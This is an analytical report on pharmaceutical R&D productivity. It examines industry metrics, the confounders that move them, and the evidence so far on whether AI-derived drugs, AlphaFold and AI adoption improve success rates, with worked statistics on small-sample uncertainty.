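IQVIA's Clinical Program Productivity Index, described in *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025), responds sooner. It combines the success rates, complexity and duration of trials, and leaves out spending, sales and everything that happens before human trials.

The index rose from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024 because better success in Phase III outweighed longer trials, while complexity stayed about the same. But the index was above 15 until 2019, so the 2024 value was still more than a fifth below the level before the pandemic. The IQVIA Institute attributed part of the improvement in 2023 to new trial designs, remote trial methods and biological markers that help predict who will respond.

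The time component worsened in 2025 as programmes lengthened to ten years. One cause was the gaps between trials, which, according to Roland's figures, had shrunk from 32 months at the pandemic peak in 2022 to 17 months in 2024 before widening again.

Small changes in these durations call for caution because IQVIA revises its figures for past years. In 2025 Roland gave the 2024 programme length as 9.3 years and enrolment as 15.9 months. A year later O'Dwyer, in Applied Clinical Trials, gave 8.9 years and 14.9 months for 2024. The one-month revision to enrolment is about 70% as large as the 1.4-month rise he reported for 2025.

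Industry-wide averages also depend on the mix of trials. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials enrolled patients faster in 2025 but made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. Because cancer trials tend to enroll slowly, the average enrollment time for all trials rose.

AI that helps run trials should affect this index first because it has the shortest lag. O'Dwyer writes that companies increasingly use AI to start up trials, find patients and handle data, yet enrolment still took longer in 2025. This is only weak evidence against a large effect so far, since nobody knows how long enrolment would have taken without the tools. Roland reported in 2026 that success rates across the industry were holding steady, despite a better Phase I record for AI-enabled programmes at small companies.

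### Deloitte's return on research

Since 2010, the consulting firm Deloitte has estimated what large drug companies can expect to earn on their research. It reports this as an internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the spending would have to grow to match the eventual profits. At 7.0%, $100 spent today becomes $197 in ten years, compared with $133 at 2.9%.

Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* covers the 20 companies that had the largest R&D budgets in 2020. It counts each company's late-stage drugs, which are those in Phase III or awaiting approval, plus some in Phase II that have a special regulatory status or a trial designed to support approval. It compares the full cost of bringing these drugs to launch, including failures, with Evaluate Pharma's forecasts of their sales, and adjusts for the chance that they fail. The result therefore reflects what analysts expect,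 and none of the drugs has yet earned anything for the use being valued.

The history comes from Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a retrospective by the departing head of the series.

| Year | Expected return | Average cost per drug launched |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | $1.19 billion |
| 2014 | 7.2% | |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Nearly $2 billion |
| 2021 | 6.8% | |
| 2022 | 1.2% | |
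| 2023 | 4.3% | |
| 2024 | 5.9% | $2.23 billion |
| 2025 | 7.0% | $2.67 billion |

Deloitte attributes the long fall to costlier trials, lower forecast sales and longer development. Part of the fall may also come from the choice of companies. Scannell warns in the OECD essay that drug research resembles a lottery. Companies attract attention after a win and then drift back towards the average, so the performance of a sample of prominent firms tends to decline even when the industry's does not. Deloitte began with 12 large companies and added others later.

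The index fell from 6.8% to its lowest point, 1.2%, in 2022 because regulators approved the most valuable COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. These products had raised the value of the pipeline in 2021, and approval moved them out of the pipeline and so out of the calculation. Deloitte calls the result a statistical artefact as much as a real collapse.

GLP-1 drugs are now raising the industry-wide figures, as COVID-19 products did in 2021. They imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite, and some newer versions also act on a related hormone, GIP. They account for 38% of the revenue Deloitte forecasts for the 2025 pipeline. Obesity drugs rose from 1% of the pipeline's forecast value in 2022 to about 25% in 2025, overtaking cancer drugs for the first time.

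The expected return rose from 5.9% to 7.0% in 2025, but excluding the GLP-1 and GIP drugs, it fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. Average forecast peak sales per drug rose from $510 million to $598 million with these drugs and fell from $370 million to $353 million without them. If they made up 5% of the drugs in the pipeline, their forecast peak sales would need to average about $5.3 billion a year to raise the overall average from $353 million to $598 million.

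A few drugs always bring in most of the money, so removing them would lower the return on any year's pipeline. The 2.9% figure is therefore not the industry's true productivity, and the median company's return is a fairer guide. That return rose only from 3.8% to 4.0%, and for two years the average has been higher than the return of three-quarters of the companies.

AI has little to do with this boom. According to The Century of Biology, biotech founders and their investors largely ignored obesity because big companies showed little interest in buying such drugs, until Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk showed that the drugs would sell. The return may also fall again soon, because the FDA approved orforglipron, Lilly's GLP-1 pill, for obesity in April 2026. Under Deloitte's rules, its use for obesity should leave the pipeline, as the COVID-19 products did.

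### Why the measures disagree

In 2025 the main series pointed in different directions.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel drugs approved by the FDA | 50 | 46 | Worse |
| Median years from first human dose to approval | 8.9 | 10 | Worse |
| Deloitte's cost per drug launched | $2,229 million | $2,671 million | Worse |
| Deloitte's expected return | 5.9% | 7.0% | Better |
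| The same without GLP-1 and GIP drugs | 3.8% | 2.9% | Worse |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the measures value a drug. Suppose an industry spends $100 billion one year and $120 billion the next, and wins 50 approvals each year. Its cost per approval rises from $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion. But if one of the second year's drugs earns as much as the other 49 together, profits almost double and the return on research goes up.

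The two measures of productivity can also diverge for decades. From the 1960s to about 2000, approvals per dollar fell steeply while the industry's financial returns stayed high, because growing profits covered the growing cost of research. According to the OECD essay, the industry's profits were about twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s, whereas its R&D spending now exceeds its profits.

Cost per drug launched depends on the size of the pipeline as well as on spending. Deloitte attributed its 20% rise in a single year to higher spending at 17 of the 20 companies and a 4.6% fall in the number of drugs in late development. If the measure were simply spending divided by the number of these drugs, the smaller pipeline would explain about five percentage points of the rise. Dropping a doubtful drug before Phase III is often wise, but it shrinks a company's pipeline and at first makes the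 company look less productive.

Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug has more than doubled since 2010. The firm says inflation is not the main reason, but US consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same years, so the increase in constant dollars is closer to 50%. That is under 3% a year, compared with 8% in the Eroom years. This fits Scannell's view that productivity stopped getting worse without clearly getting better.

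### AI in the industry totals

Deloitte concludes that AI's promised savings in time and cost have "not yet been realized at scale". It blames companies for running AI as separate pilot projects in individual departments, and advises them to build it into the whole process. Deloitte has a commercial interest in this explanation, since companies hire consultants for such work, and the figures are not enough to test it. The lag between discovery and late-stage trials would explain the missing savings equally well, since most drugs in the 2025 late-stage pipeline must have left the laboratory before ChatGPT appeared.

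The retrospective gives more reason to be patient with AI than to dismiss it. Every edition of the series named a technology, such as genomics or personalised medicine, as the likely cure for low productivity, and each took longer than its supporters expected. Deloitte now proposes to judge AI by whether it reduces Phase III failures, which it calls the biggest driver of rising costs. In Paul's figures, Phase II mattered more. Deloitte may have chosen Phase III partly because it studies late-stage pipelines, which leave out most drugs that fail in Phase II.

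Scannell asks AI's supporters to explain why it should raise the industry's output when cheaper sequencing, X-ray images of proteins and genetically altered mice did not. He points out that researchers have used computers in chemistry and structural biology for decades, and that productivity fell throughout. In the OECD essay, he expected AI to have a modest near-term effect on the industry because the technology had advanced furthest in steps that rarely limit drug research. The essay predates the latest systems, but he made much the same argument to Lubroth, while calling many of the new tools "incredibly useful".

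Approvals per dollar may stay flat even when drug discovery methods improve. The Century of Biology estimates that drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetic data are two to three times as likely to succeed as those without it, and biologics succeed about twice as often as conventional small molecules. If so, technical gains spread through the industry while approvals per dollar stayed flat, presumably because other things got worse at the same time. AI could likewise be helping without raising approvals per dollar.

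The essay, by an investor in young biotech companies, predicts that AI's benefits will show first in the returns of small firms that do the discovery work. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department that put non-clinical research at only 7% of out-of-pocket spending on a drug, compared with a third in Paul's figures. For a small company that sells its drug after Phase II, the share is about 30%. Halving the cost of that work would cut such a company's spending by about 15%, but the industry's by only 3.5%. Deloitte's cost per drug changed by much more than that in 2025 alone.

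## What else moves the figures, and attempts to isolate AI's part

Drug companies adopted AI while regulators, investors and competitors were also changing how drug research works. Those changes affect the same productivity figures, so an analyst who overlooks these confounders may credit AI with their effects. Because AI-enabled drugs make up roughly 1% of programmes, several confounders have probably moved the industry totals more than AI has.

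### Changes at the FDA

In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with tests on human cells and computer models of toxicity. In June it announced a voucher that promises selected companies a decision one to two months after they submit a complete application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders wrote that one large trial instead of the usual two, plus confirming evidence, would normally be enough for approval.

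The next table puts these changes through Paul's cost model, as if each applied to every drug.

| Change | Out-of-pocket cost per launch ($m) | Cost per launch with capital ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 873 | 1,778 |
| Review takes nine months less | 873 (0%) | 1,646 (−7%) |
| Phase III costs half as much | 756 (−13%) | 1,622 (−9%) |
| Preclinical safety work costs half as much and takes six months less | 842 (−4%) | 1,667 (−6%) |
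| All of these together | 725 (−17%) | 1,398 (−21%) |

These are upper limits, because few drugs get vouchers and many cancer and rare-disease drugs already won approval on a single trial. Still, a 21% saving would be close to the 25% that the same model gives for raising Phase II success from 34% to 50%, and it would involve no gain in biological knowledge.

Faster review also brings approvals forward. If 13 applications a year each got a decision nine months sooner, about ten extra approvals would appear in the year the change took effect, and the count would then return to its old level. By 9 October 2026 the FDA was about ten approvals ahead of its ten-year average pace, so faster review could in principle explain the whole excess.

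Requiring less evidence raises success rates for both effective and ineffective drugs. At the conventional threshold, about one in 40 ineffective drugs would pass a single trial by luck, and one in 1,600 would pass two. An effective drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial has an 81% chance of passing both. If companies run one trial instead of two, the Phase III success rate rises, and an analyst looking only at the rate could mistake this for better drugs.

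The government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, which would tend to slow reviews. The effect of the plan to replace animal testing is hard to separate from AI's effect, because the computer models that replace the animals include AI models. If antibody drugs reach the clinic sooner, that will be due partly to the models and partly to the rule that lets companies rely on them. The IQVIA Institute lists regulators' efforts to speed up development and the growing use of AI under the same key finding.

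### China

The 30 new medicines that launched only in China made up more than a third of the worldwide total for 2025. That total depends heavily on how China's drug industry and regulator are doing, so a rise in it is weak evidence about AI's contribution.

China's growth affects American figures mainly through licensing. Deals between Chinese and international companies reached a record in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, even though companies based in China started fewer trials than the year before. A company that licenses a molecule pays fees instead of doing the discovery work. The same deal can lower the cost per approval or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the analyst counts those fees as research spending.

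Licensing can also improve a buyer's success rates. Chinese hospitals run many small, doctor-led trials, which can give a drug to its first patients before the company has gone through the full national application. A buyer who waits for those early results can pick drugs that already look promising, and its Phase I and Phase II success rates will then be higher than those of a company that took its molecules straight from the laboratory.

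The size of the effect on American approvals is uncertain, partly because a licensed drug usually appears in the statistics under the buyer's name. Chinese laboratories also make AI's part harder to isolate, because some AI drug companies use them to make and test molecules. A short time to the clinic may be due as much to quick, cheap chemistry as to better predictions.

### Genetic evidence and types of molecule

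Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a drug whose mechanism has support from human genetics is 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to launch as one without it. The advantage was largest in Phases II and III. Their comparison is observational, and companies may put more effort into programmes they already trust, but extra effort alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

If the share of programmes aimed at such targets rose from 5% to 15%, the industry's average success rate would rise by about 15%, even if nothing else changed. AI-enabled drugs, with a 1% share of programmes, would have to succeed about 16 times as often as other drugs to raise the average by the same amount.

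AI can help find targets in genetic data, and the gain is then partly AI's. But a company that designs a molecule with AI against a target geneticists had already confirmed has a better chance of success whatever software it uses. Comparing its success rate with the industry's would attribute the benefit of the geneticists' work to the software.

The kind of molecule also affects success rates. The Century of Biology estimated that biologics succeed about twice as often as small molecules, so a shift towards antibodies and other large molecules should raise the average. The IQVIA Institute found that small molecules fell from 72% of Phase I trials in 2016 to 60% in 2023. If everything else succeeded twice as often, that shift alone would raise the overall success rate by about 9%. The estimate is rough because "everything else" includes vaccines and cell therapies, and the percentages are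 shares of trials, not drugs.

Chancellor showed that measured success fell over much of that period, so other influences must have outweighed this one. The shift has also partly reversed. Small molecules were back at 62% of Phase I trials in 2025, and at larger companies their share rose from 61% in 2022 to 66%. Comparing AI-designed drugs with an industry average that mixes small molecules and antibodies would understate the performance of the small molecules and overstate that of the antibodies.

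### The funding cycle

Funding for drug research rises and falls. Nature Biotechnology (2026) reports that companies' up-front payments for rights to partners' drugs and technology fell from $18.9 billion in 2020 to $9.2 billion in 2022, then climbed back to $17.1 billion in 2025. The number of deals did not recover, with 649 in 2020 and 468 in 2025. Venture investors have likewise made fewer and larger investments since 2022.

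When money is plentiful, companies start projects they would otherwise have skipped. Spending rises at once, and success rates fall a few years later, when the weaker drugs are tested in patients. When money is scarce, companies drop the weakest projects first. Suppose a company has 100 programmes with an average success rate of 10%, and it drops the 30 weakest, which would have succeeded 4% of the time. The success rate of the remaining 70 is 12.6%, a rise of about a quarter, though the company can expect to launch about one fewer medicine. If a database records the 30 dropped programmes as failures, the same decision first lowers the measured rate.

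AI companies are on a different funding cycle from other drug companies. The IQVIA Institute reports that biotechnology funding and large companies' research spending slowed in 2025, though both stayed well above their levels before the pandemic. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* describes a surge of money into AI drug discovery in 2026. A well-funded company can make more variants of a molecule, or run steps in parallel that a poorer one runs in turn, such as starting manufacturing before the safety results are in. This shortens its time to clinic, so an analyst comparing AI companies with others in 2026 would partly be measuring the difference in funding.

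### Crowding on known targets

Many companies now pursue the same few targets. Shaywitz reports Daphne Koller's figures for the 2024 pipeline, in which 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs against it, accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairs. The pipeline had nearly doubled in the previous decade, but the number of novel targets entering it each year had fallen sharply. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the pipeline doubled while yearly approvals stayed at several dozen, and concludes that development is the bottleneck. Formation Bio makes its money from developing drugs, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the underlying counts come from a standard industry database and the FDA.

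Crowding raises some measures of productivity and lowers others. A drug against a proven target is more likely to work, which should help it through Phase II. But competition for trial patients slows enrolment, and the drug has to beat whatever reached the market first, which makes Phase III harder. Some companies drop a good drug because a rival is too far ahead, and this counts as a failure in phase transition rates. Approvals may rise while the value of each one falls. The GLP-1 drugs are an exception so far, because their market has grown fast enough for several companies to profit at once.

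Bruce Booth, who invests in young biotech companies, argued in October 2026 that AI will lower the industry's aggregate R&D productivity for the next three to five years before improving it. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) sets out the argument.

Booth starts from a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that sequencing the human genome would flood companies with unvalidated targets, increasing failure rates, costs and development times. Productivity did decline in the following years. Booth expects a similar flood from AI, which lets a small team design molecules that once required a large company's research department. The models learn from existing data, so they work best on familiar targets and chemistry, and Booth says they predict poorly elsewhere.

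Booth therefore expects many more candidates against targets that are already popular. By his count, each of the top eight targets has more than 100 programmes worldwide, and at least 30 targets have more than 30. The new candidates will need toxicity studies, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, all in short supply, and many will turn out no better than existing treatments. Booth grants that patients may benefit, since the best drug may come out of a crowded field, but his claim is about the return on the industry's total investment.

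The comparison with the genome is loose. Companies that chased unvalidated targets after 2001 often failed because the biology was wrong. The companies Booth describes will crowd into targets that everyone trusts, so more of their drugs should work, but more should fail for commercial reasons. The mechanism he describes still fits the arithmetic of extra candidates, and the shortage of trial patients does not depend on the analogy.

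Pearlman makes a similar forecast for a different reason. He thinks drug research is short of knowledge about whether acting on a target will help patients, which companies mostly gain in Phase II and which AI has barely changed. On this view, working on more novel targets would not relieve the congestion, because each of those drugs would face the same test with worse odds. Booth's timetable for recovery has less support than his forecast of congestion. It depends on something easing the bottlenecks within about five years.

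Booth's forecast also makes productivity harder to use as a measure of AI. If aggregate productivity falls between now and 2031, a sceptic will say that AI did not help, and Booth can say that AI made molecules so cheap that companies produced too many. To tell which explanation is right, an analyst would have to compare how drugs against the same target perform in patients.

### Ways of separating AI's effect

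Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) covers a survey by the investment bank TD Cowen in which 80 industry leaders and insiders estimated that AI cuts preclinical costs and timelines by up to 70%. That figure is a best case, and the respondents had no way to know how their companies would have done without AI.

Economists try to construct that second version from data. The table shows the main methods they have used in this field.

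| Method | Comparison | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | AI users with non-users who looked alike beforehand | Differences the researchers measured, such as size or past output | Differences they did not measure, such as ambition |
| Before and after adoption | Each company or scientist with itself at an earlier date | Lasting differences between companies or scientists | Anything else that changed when AI arrived |
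| By target novelty | Proteins that AI revealed with proteins whose shapes were already known | Changes that affect all of biology equally, and the choice of who adopts AI | Events that affect one group of proteins more than the other |

Researchers usually combine a before-and-after comparison with a control group, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose papers on one group of proteins grow by 34% after an AI tool appears, while papers on a group that the tool did not affect grow by 10%. The 10% is an estimate of how much the first group would have grown without the tool. The tool's estimated effect is therefore 1.34 divided by 1.10, an increase of about 22%.

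One method compares the change in productivity at companies that adopted AI with the change at companies that did not. Industry-wide confounders, such as a new FDA rule or a funding boom, cancel out if they raise both groups' figures by the same proportion. The method works poorly for decisions that a company makes alongside its decision to use AI. If a company starts licensing from China, moves to genetically supported targets and hires AI specialists in the same year, comparing it with its own past won't show which of these helped.

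### Studies of companies

Lou and Wu (2021), in *AI on Drugs*, studied 644 drug and biotechnology companies from 2010 to 2019. They scored each company's AI capability from its AI-related patents and its job advertisements asking for AI skills. They then tested whether the same company brought more new drug candidates to the preclinical stage in years when its score was higher, adjusting for changes common to all the companies each year and for the company's research spending, staff and total patents.

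A company whose score rose by one standard deviation found 3% more new candidates. More than 40% of the effect came from machine learning. General computing capability had no significant effect. AI skills helped mainly when the same employee also knew drug research.

A 3% gain is small. A company that finds five candidates a year would find one extra every six or seven years. Lou and Wu call the gain potentially substantial, because good candidates are hard to find and one of them might be a breakthrough.

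Successful companies might simply have more money to spend on AI, which would produce the same pattern even if AI did not help. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a company more likely to use AI but should not otherwise affect its drugs. They chose the AI capability of companies in other industries whose patents the drug company cited, because a company that draws on ideas from AI-rich firms can adopt AI more easily. The results held, but the method assumes that these links bring the company no other benefit, and a company that draws on ideas from other industries may be better at research in general.

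Lou and Wu also scored 13,699 small molecules on how much their structures differed from earlier drugs. AI capability was associated with more drugs of medium novelty (2.8% per standard deviation), but had no significant effect on close copies of existing drugs or on highly novel ones. It also helped more when scientists knew how the drug worked. Lou and Wu argue that this pattern counts against the spare-money explanation, since a rich, inventive company should do better at every level of novelty.

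The argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks. The data contained about a twelfth as many highly novel drugs as medium-novelty ones, and about a ninth as many drugs with no known mechanism as drugs with one. When counts are this low, the main method responds more to the number of extra drugs than to the percentage gain, so an equal percentage gain would look about twelve times smaller for highly novel drugs than for medium-novelty ones. A second method that measures percentages gave results in the same direction, which lends the argument some support.

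The study also relied on job advertisements and patents, but the advertised jobs may have gone unfilled and project teams may not have used the patented inventions. A preclinical candidate may still fail in patients, as most do. The data end in 2019, before AlphaFold's breakthrough and before chatbots, so the 3% applies to an earlier generation of AI.

Kwon, Park and Lee looked further along the process, at clinical trials, in *How Does AI Change Drug Development?*, a working paper presented in 2025. They also measured AI capability from job advertisements, and counted the trials each company started in each phase. AI capability had no significant overall effect. It was associated with more trials that refined earlier work, but not with more trials of something new. The link was stronger for biologics than for small molecules and stronger in early phases, and it was undetectable in Phase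 III.

The two results are compatible, because if AI raised the number of candidates by 3% and most candidates never reach late trials, any effect on Phase III would be far too small to detect. Kwon and her colleagues also counted trials, not their outcomes, so a company that used AI to cancel trials that would have failed would look no better by this measure and might look worse.

### What AlphaFold did in the laboratory

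AlphaFold 2 offers a cleaner test of AI's effect than company strategy does, because it did one well-defined job and arrived suddenly. In July 2021 scientists got free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures, and the total later passed 200 million. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. If AI for biology speeds up drug research, the effect might appear here first.

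Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, examined about five million papers, patents and protein structures. They matched researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with similar researchers who did not, and also compared them with people who built on other recent advances in the field. Those who used AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures. The gain shrank as the measure moved closer to medicine:

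| Outcome | Researchers or laboratories that built on AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more |
| Papers published | 2.5% more for researchers, 5.1% for laboratories |
| Disease-related publication | 9.3% more likely for researchers, 5.0% for laboratories |
| Citations in clinical articles | No significant change |

Papers that cited AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural-biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers who wrote them saw no significant overall gain in clinical citations. One explanation is that scientists used the tool on projects that were already closer to medicine, which would raise clinical citations for those papers without raising the scientists' totals. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that clinical citations may be too rare for a general effect to be detectable.

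In its study of AlphaFold 2, the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that matching cannot settle whether the tool made people more productive or productive people adopted it. The lab also inferred use from citations, which probably overstates how much people relied on the tool. It did the study as an independent assessment, with support from Google DeepMind, AlphaFold's developer. The finding on applied outcomes matters most here and is the least favorable to the funder. In a separate essay, the lab described the impact on those outcomes as "moderate and mixed".

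Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, avoided the question of who adopts AI by comparing proteins instead of people. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% of the proteins in their database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2, and these served as the control group because a prediction added little new information about them. For the rest, a prediction added a lot.

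Research on proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins with solved ones, and the relative increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021, which supports the comparison. In 2024, papers on the previously unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on the solved ones, so an unrelated event in 2021 is an unlikely cause of the increase.

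Hill and Stein then looked at bioactivity tests, an early step in drug discovery that checks whether a molecule binds to a protein or affects it. They found no significant rise in tests on the previously unsolved proteins in the three years after the release. The uncertainty was wide, so there may still have been an effect. Companies also keep many of their tests private, and the public database that Hill and Stein used would miss those.

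The explanation they find more plausible is that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug project. Scientists first need to know what the protein does and whether it causes disease. That work has increased, and drug research may follow once it is further along. Another possible explanation is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins that make good drug targets. But the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them, so plenty remain.

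This comparison also has a weakness, because it measures one group only against the other. If research on unsolved proteins rose by a tenth and research on solved ones fell by a tenth, the method would show a gain of 22%, even though total research might not have grown. Solved proteins also started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones, and more than 60 times as much bioactivity data. Hill and Stein assume that, without AlphaFold, both groups would have grown by the same percentage. That is more plausible for papers than for drug tests, where a fashionable target can attract hundreds of experiments in a year.

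*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) measures how much of each protein's length AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence, then tracks how many experimental structures scientists deposited for 530,495 proteins. For a protein with high-confidence predictions along its whole length, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that did appear were mostly for close relatives of solved proteins.

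These results seem to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that the overall rate of experimental structure determination barely changed. Both can be true if laboratories shifted effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, which would widen the gap between the groups while the total stayed flat. The conflict over novelty is harder to resolve. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that users of AlphaFold 2 worked on more unusual structures, whereas Mohnen and Gans found fewer structures with new shapes or from new protein families. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's result may arise partly because the scientists who adopted AlphaFold 2 were more adventurous to begin with. Mohnen and Gans reduce that selection problem by following proteins instead of scientists, but well-predicted proteins tend to be the most studied ones, and they can adjust for this only as far as they can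 measure it.

Mohnen and Gans found that structures of proteins in different working shapes, and of proteins with another molecule bound to them, became more common. This may be the most relevant result for drug research, because chemists use these structures to improve a drug. AlphaFold 2 may therefore have helped most with chemistry against familiar targets. Lou and Wu similarly found that earlier AI helped most where the mechanism was known.

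If AI steers companies towards familiar targets, it is also one of the causes of crowding. For a fair comparison, an analyst would normally match AI projects with others against equally familiar targets. But this adjustment would then remove not only the confounder but also part of AI's effect, including the congestion that Booth predicts. The matched comparison would show whether AI makes a better molecule for a given target, but not how AI affects the choice of target.

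## Success rates of AI-derived drugs compared with others

Industry totals include so few AI-derived drugs that even a large improvement among them would barely change the totals. Analysts have therefore begun to compare the trial success rates of AI-derived drugs with those of other drugs. So far, AI-derived drugs have succeeded unusually often in Phase I and about as often as other drugs in Phase II. Both findings come from small samples, and analysts disagree about which drugs count as AI-derived.

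### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues at the consulting firm BCG published the first such analysis, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, in 2024. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that they screened more than 100 "AI-native" biotechnology companies, which build their research around AI from the start. According to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the analysis, Jayatunga's team sorted the drugs by what AI had contributed: finding the target, discovering a small molecule, biologic or vaccine, or matching an existing drug to a new disease. Some drugs fell into more than one group.

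Jayatunga and colleagues found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015, and the number had grown by more than 60% a year. About half of those in Phases I and II were cancer drugs.

| | Completed by December 2023 | Succeeded | Success rate | Historical rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 24 | 21 | 87.5% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 30% to 40% |

They combined these results with the historical success rate for Phase III and estimated that R&D productivity could double. They warned that the sample was small and excluded drugs that large companies discovered with AI, and that the rates might change a good deal as more results came in.

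The comparison depends on what counts as success. A transition rate such as Chancellor's generally treats any programme that stops as a failure, whatever the reason. Jayatunga and colleagues seem to have used a similar rule, since they attributed several failures to business decisions. For example, two abandoned drugs would count as failures under this rule but as successes under one based on trial results. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, notes that the developers of DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, abandoned it after Phase I despite a good safety profile. MedCity News (2026) reports that the AI company Recursion dropped a drug that had met the safety goal of its Phase II trial.

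Commercial decisions could also make AI-derived drugs look worse than they are. If two of the six Phase II failures were commercial, the success rate among the remaining eight drugs would be 50%. But companies also drop other drugs for commercial reasons, so a fair comparison would have to remove those failures from the historical rate too.

### How much a small sample can establish

A 95% confidence interval is the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed result. The interval is about 68% to 97% for 21 successes out of 24, and about 12% to 74% for four out of ten. These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that the drugs' results are independent.

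The lower end of the Phase I interval is just above 65%, the top of the historical range, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result if that range is the right comparison. But published Phase I rates vary widely. The next table gives the chance of at least 21 successes in 24 if AI-derived drugs had the same underlying success rate as other drugs, and the number of uncounted failures that would erase the advantage.

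| Phase I rate for other drugs | Where the rate comes from | Chance of 21 or more successes in 24 | Missing failures that would erase the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | Chancellor, 2014–2023 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 |
| 65% | Top of Jayatunga's historical range | 1.3% | 8 |
| 70% | FDA's guide | 4% | 6 |
| 75% | Roughly Chancellor's rate for 2006–08 | 12% | 4 |

If the data missed one failure, the bottom of the interval would fall from 68% to 64%, which is within the historical range. The advantage is therefore clear against a recent industry average but fragile against higher estimates of the historical rate.

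The Phase II result is much less informative. Jayatunga and colleagues accurately describe it as in line with historical rates, but it is also compatible with AI-derived drugs doing much better or considerably worse than others. If AI had raised the true success rate to 60%, about twice the usual rate, ten drugs would still produce four or fewer successes about one time in six.

PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, interpreted very similar figures as an improvement. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook compared a Phase II success rate of 40% with an industry average of 29%, and predicted that the overall chance of success might rise from about 8% to 18%. PitchBook noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials.

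Chancellor's rates show how much such a forecast depends on Phase II. They give a 6.7% chance of getting from Phase I to approval. Raising the Phase I rate to 87.5% increases this to 12.4%, and also raising the Phase II rate to 40% increases it to 17.7%. Using the low ends of the two rates' confidence intervals gives 4%, and using the high ends gives 36%. That range is somewhat wider than a true 95% interval, because both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but even a narrower one would include 6.7%, meaning no improvement.

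An analyst can calculate how many programmes it would take to settle the matter. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is then:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups, and p̄ is their average.

| Phase II rate without AI | Phase II rate with AI | Programmes needed in each group |
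|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | About 1,380 |
| 30% | 40% | About 360 |
| 30% | 50% | About 90 |
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |

Comparing AI-derived drugs with thousands of others reduces the number of AI-derived drugs needed, but distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one still takes about 170. IntuitionLabs cites a tracker, Medspark, that counted just over 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026. If all of them were still in Phase I and 75% passed, about 130 would reach Phase II. A doubling of the Phase II success rate could become visible within a few years, but a ten-point gain, though still valuable, will take much longer to confirm.

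### IQVIA's comparison at small companies

The IQVIA Institute made a more careful comparison in 2026. According to Roland, it compared AI-enabled programmes at "emerging biopharma" companies, its term for small and young drug companies, with programmes that did not use AI at companies of the same kind and size. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, well above the comparison group's rate. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had passed through Phase III to compare.

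The design addresses two weaknesses in the BCG analysis. Phase I success has fallen substantially since 2006, so historical averages mix periods with very different rates, whereas IQVIA's two groups cover the same years. Small companies also make different decisions from large ones, and comparing similar companies removes much of that difference. The institute also checked that AI had contributed to each programme instead of relying on companies' descriptions.

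Roland describes matching by company type and size, but not by disease, target or type of molecule, and AI-enabled programmes could differ from the others on all of these. Roland also calls the cohort "relatively small" without giving the number of programmes. The confidence interval around 75% would run from about 51% to 91% with 20 programmes, 59% to 87% with 40, and 65% to 83% with 100.

The 75% success rate is lower than BCG's 87.5%, but the difference may not be meaningful. The confidence intervals would overlap at any of these sample sizes, and the two teams used different companies and periods. Small early samples that attract attention for their striking results also tend to overstate the effect.

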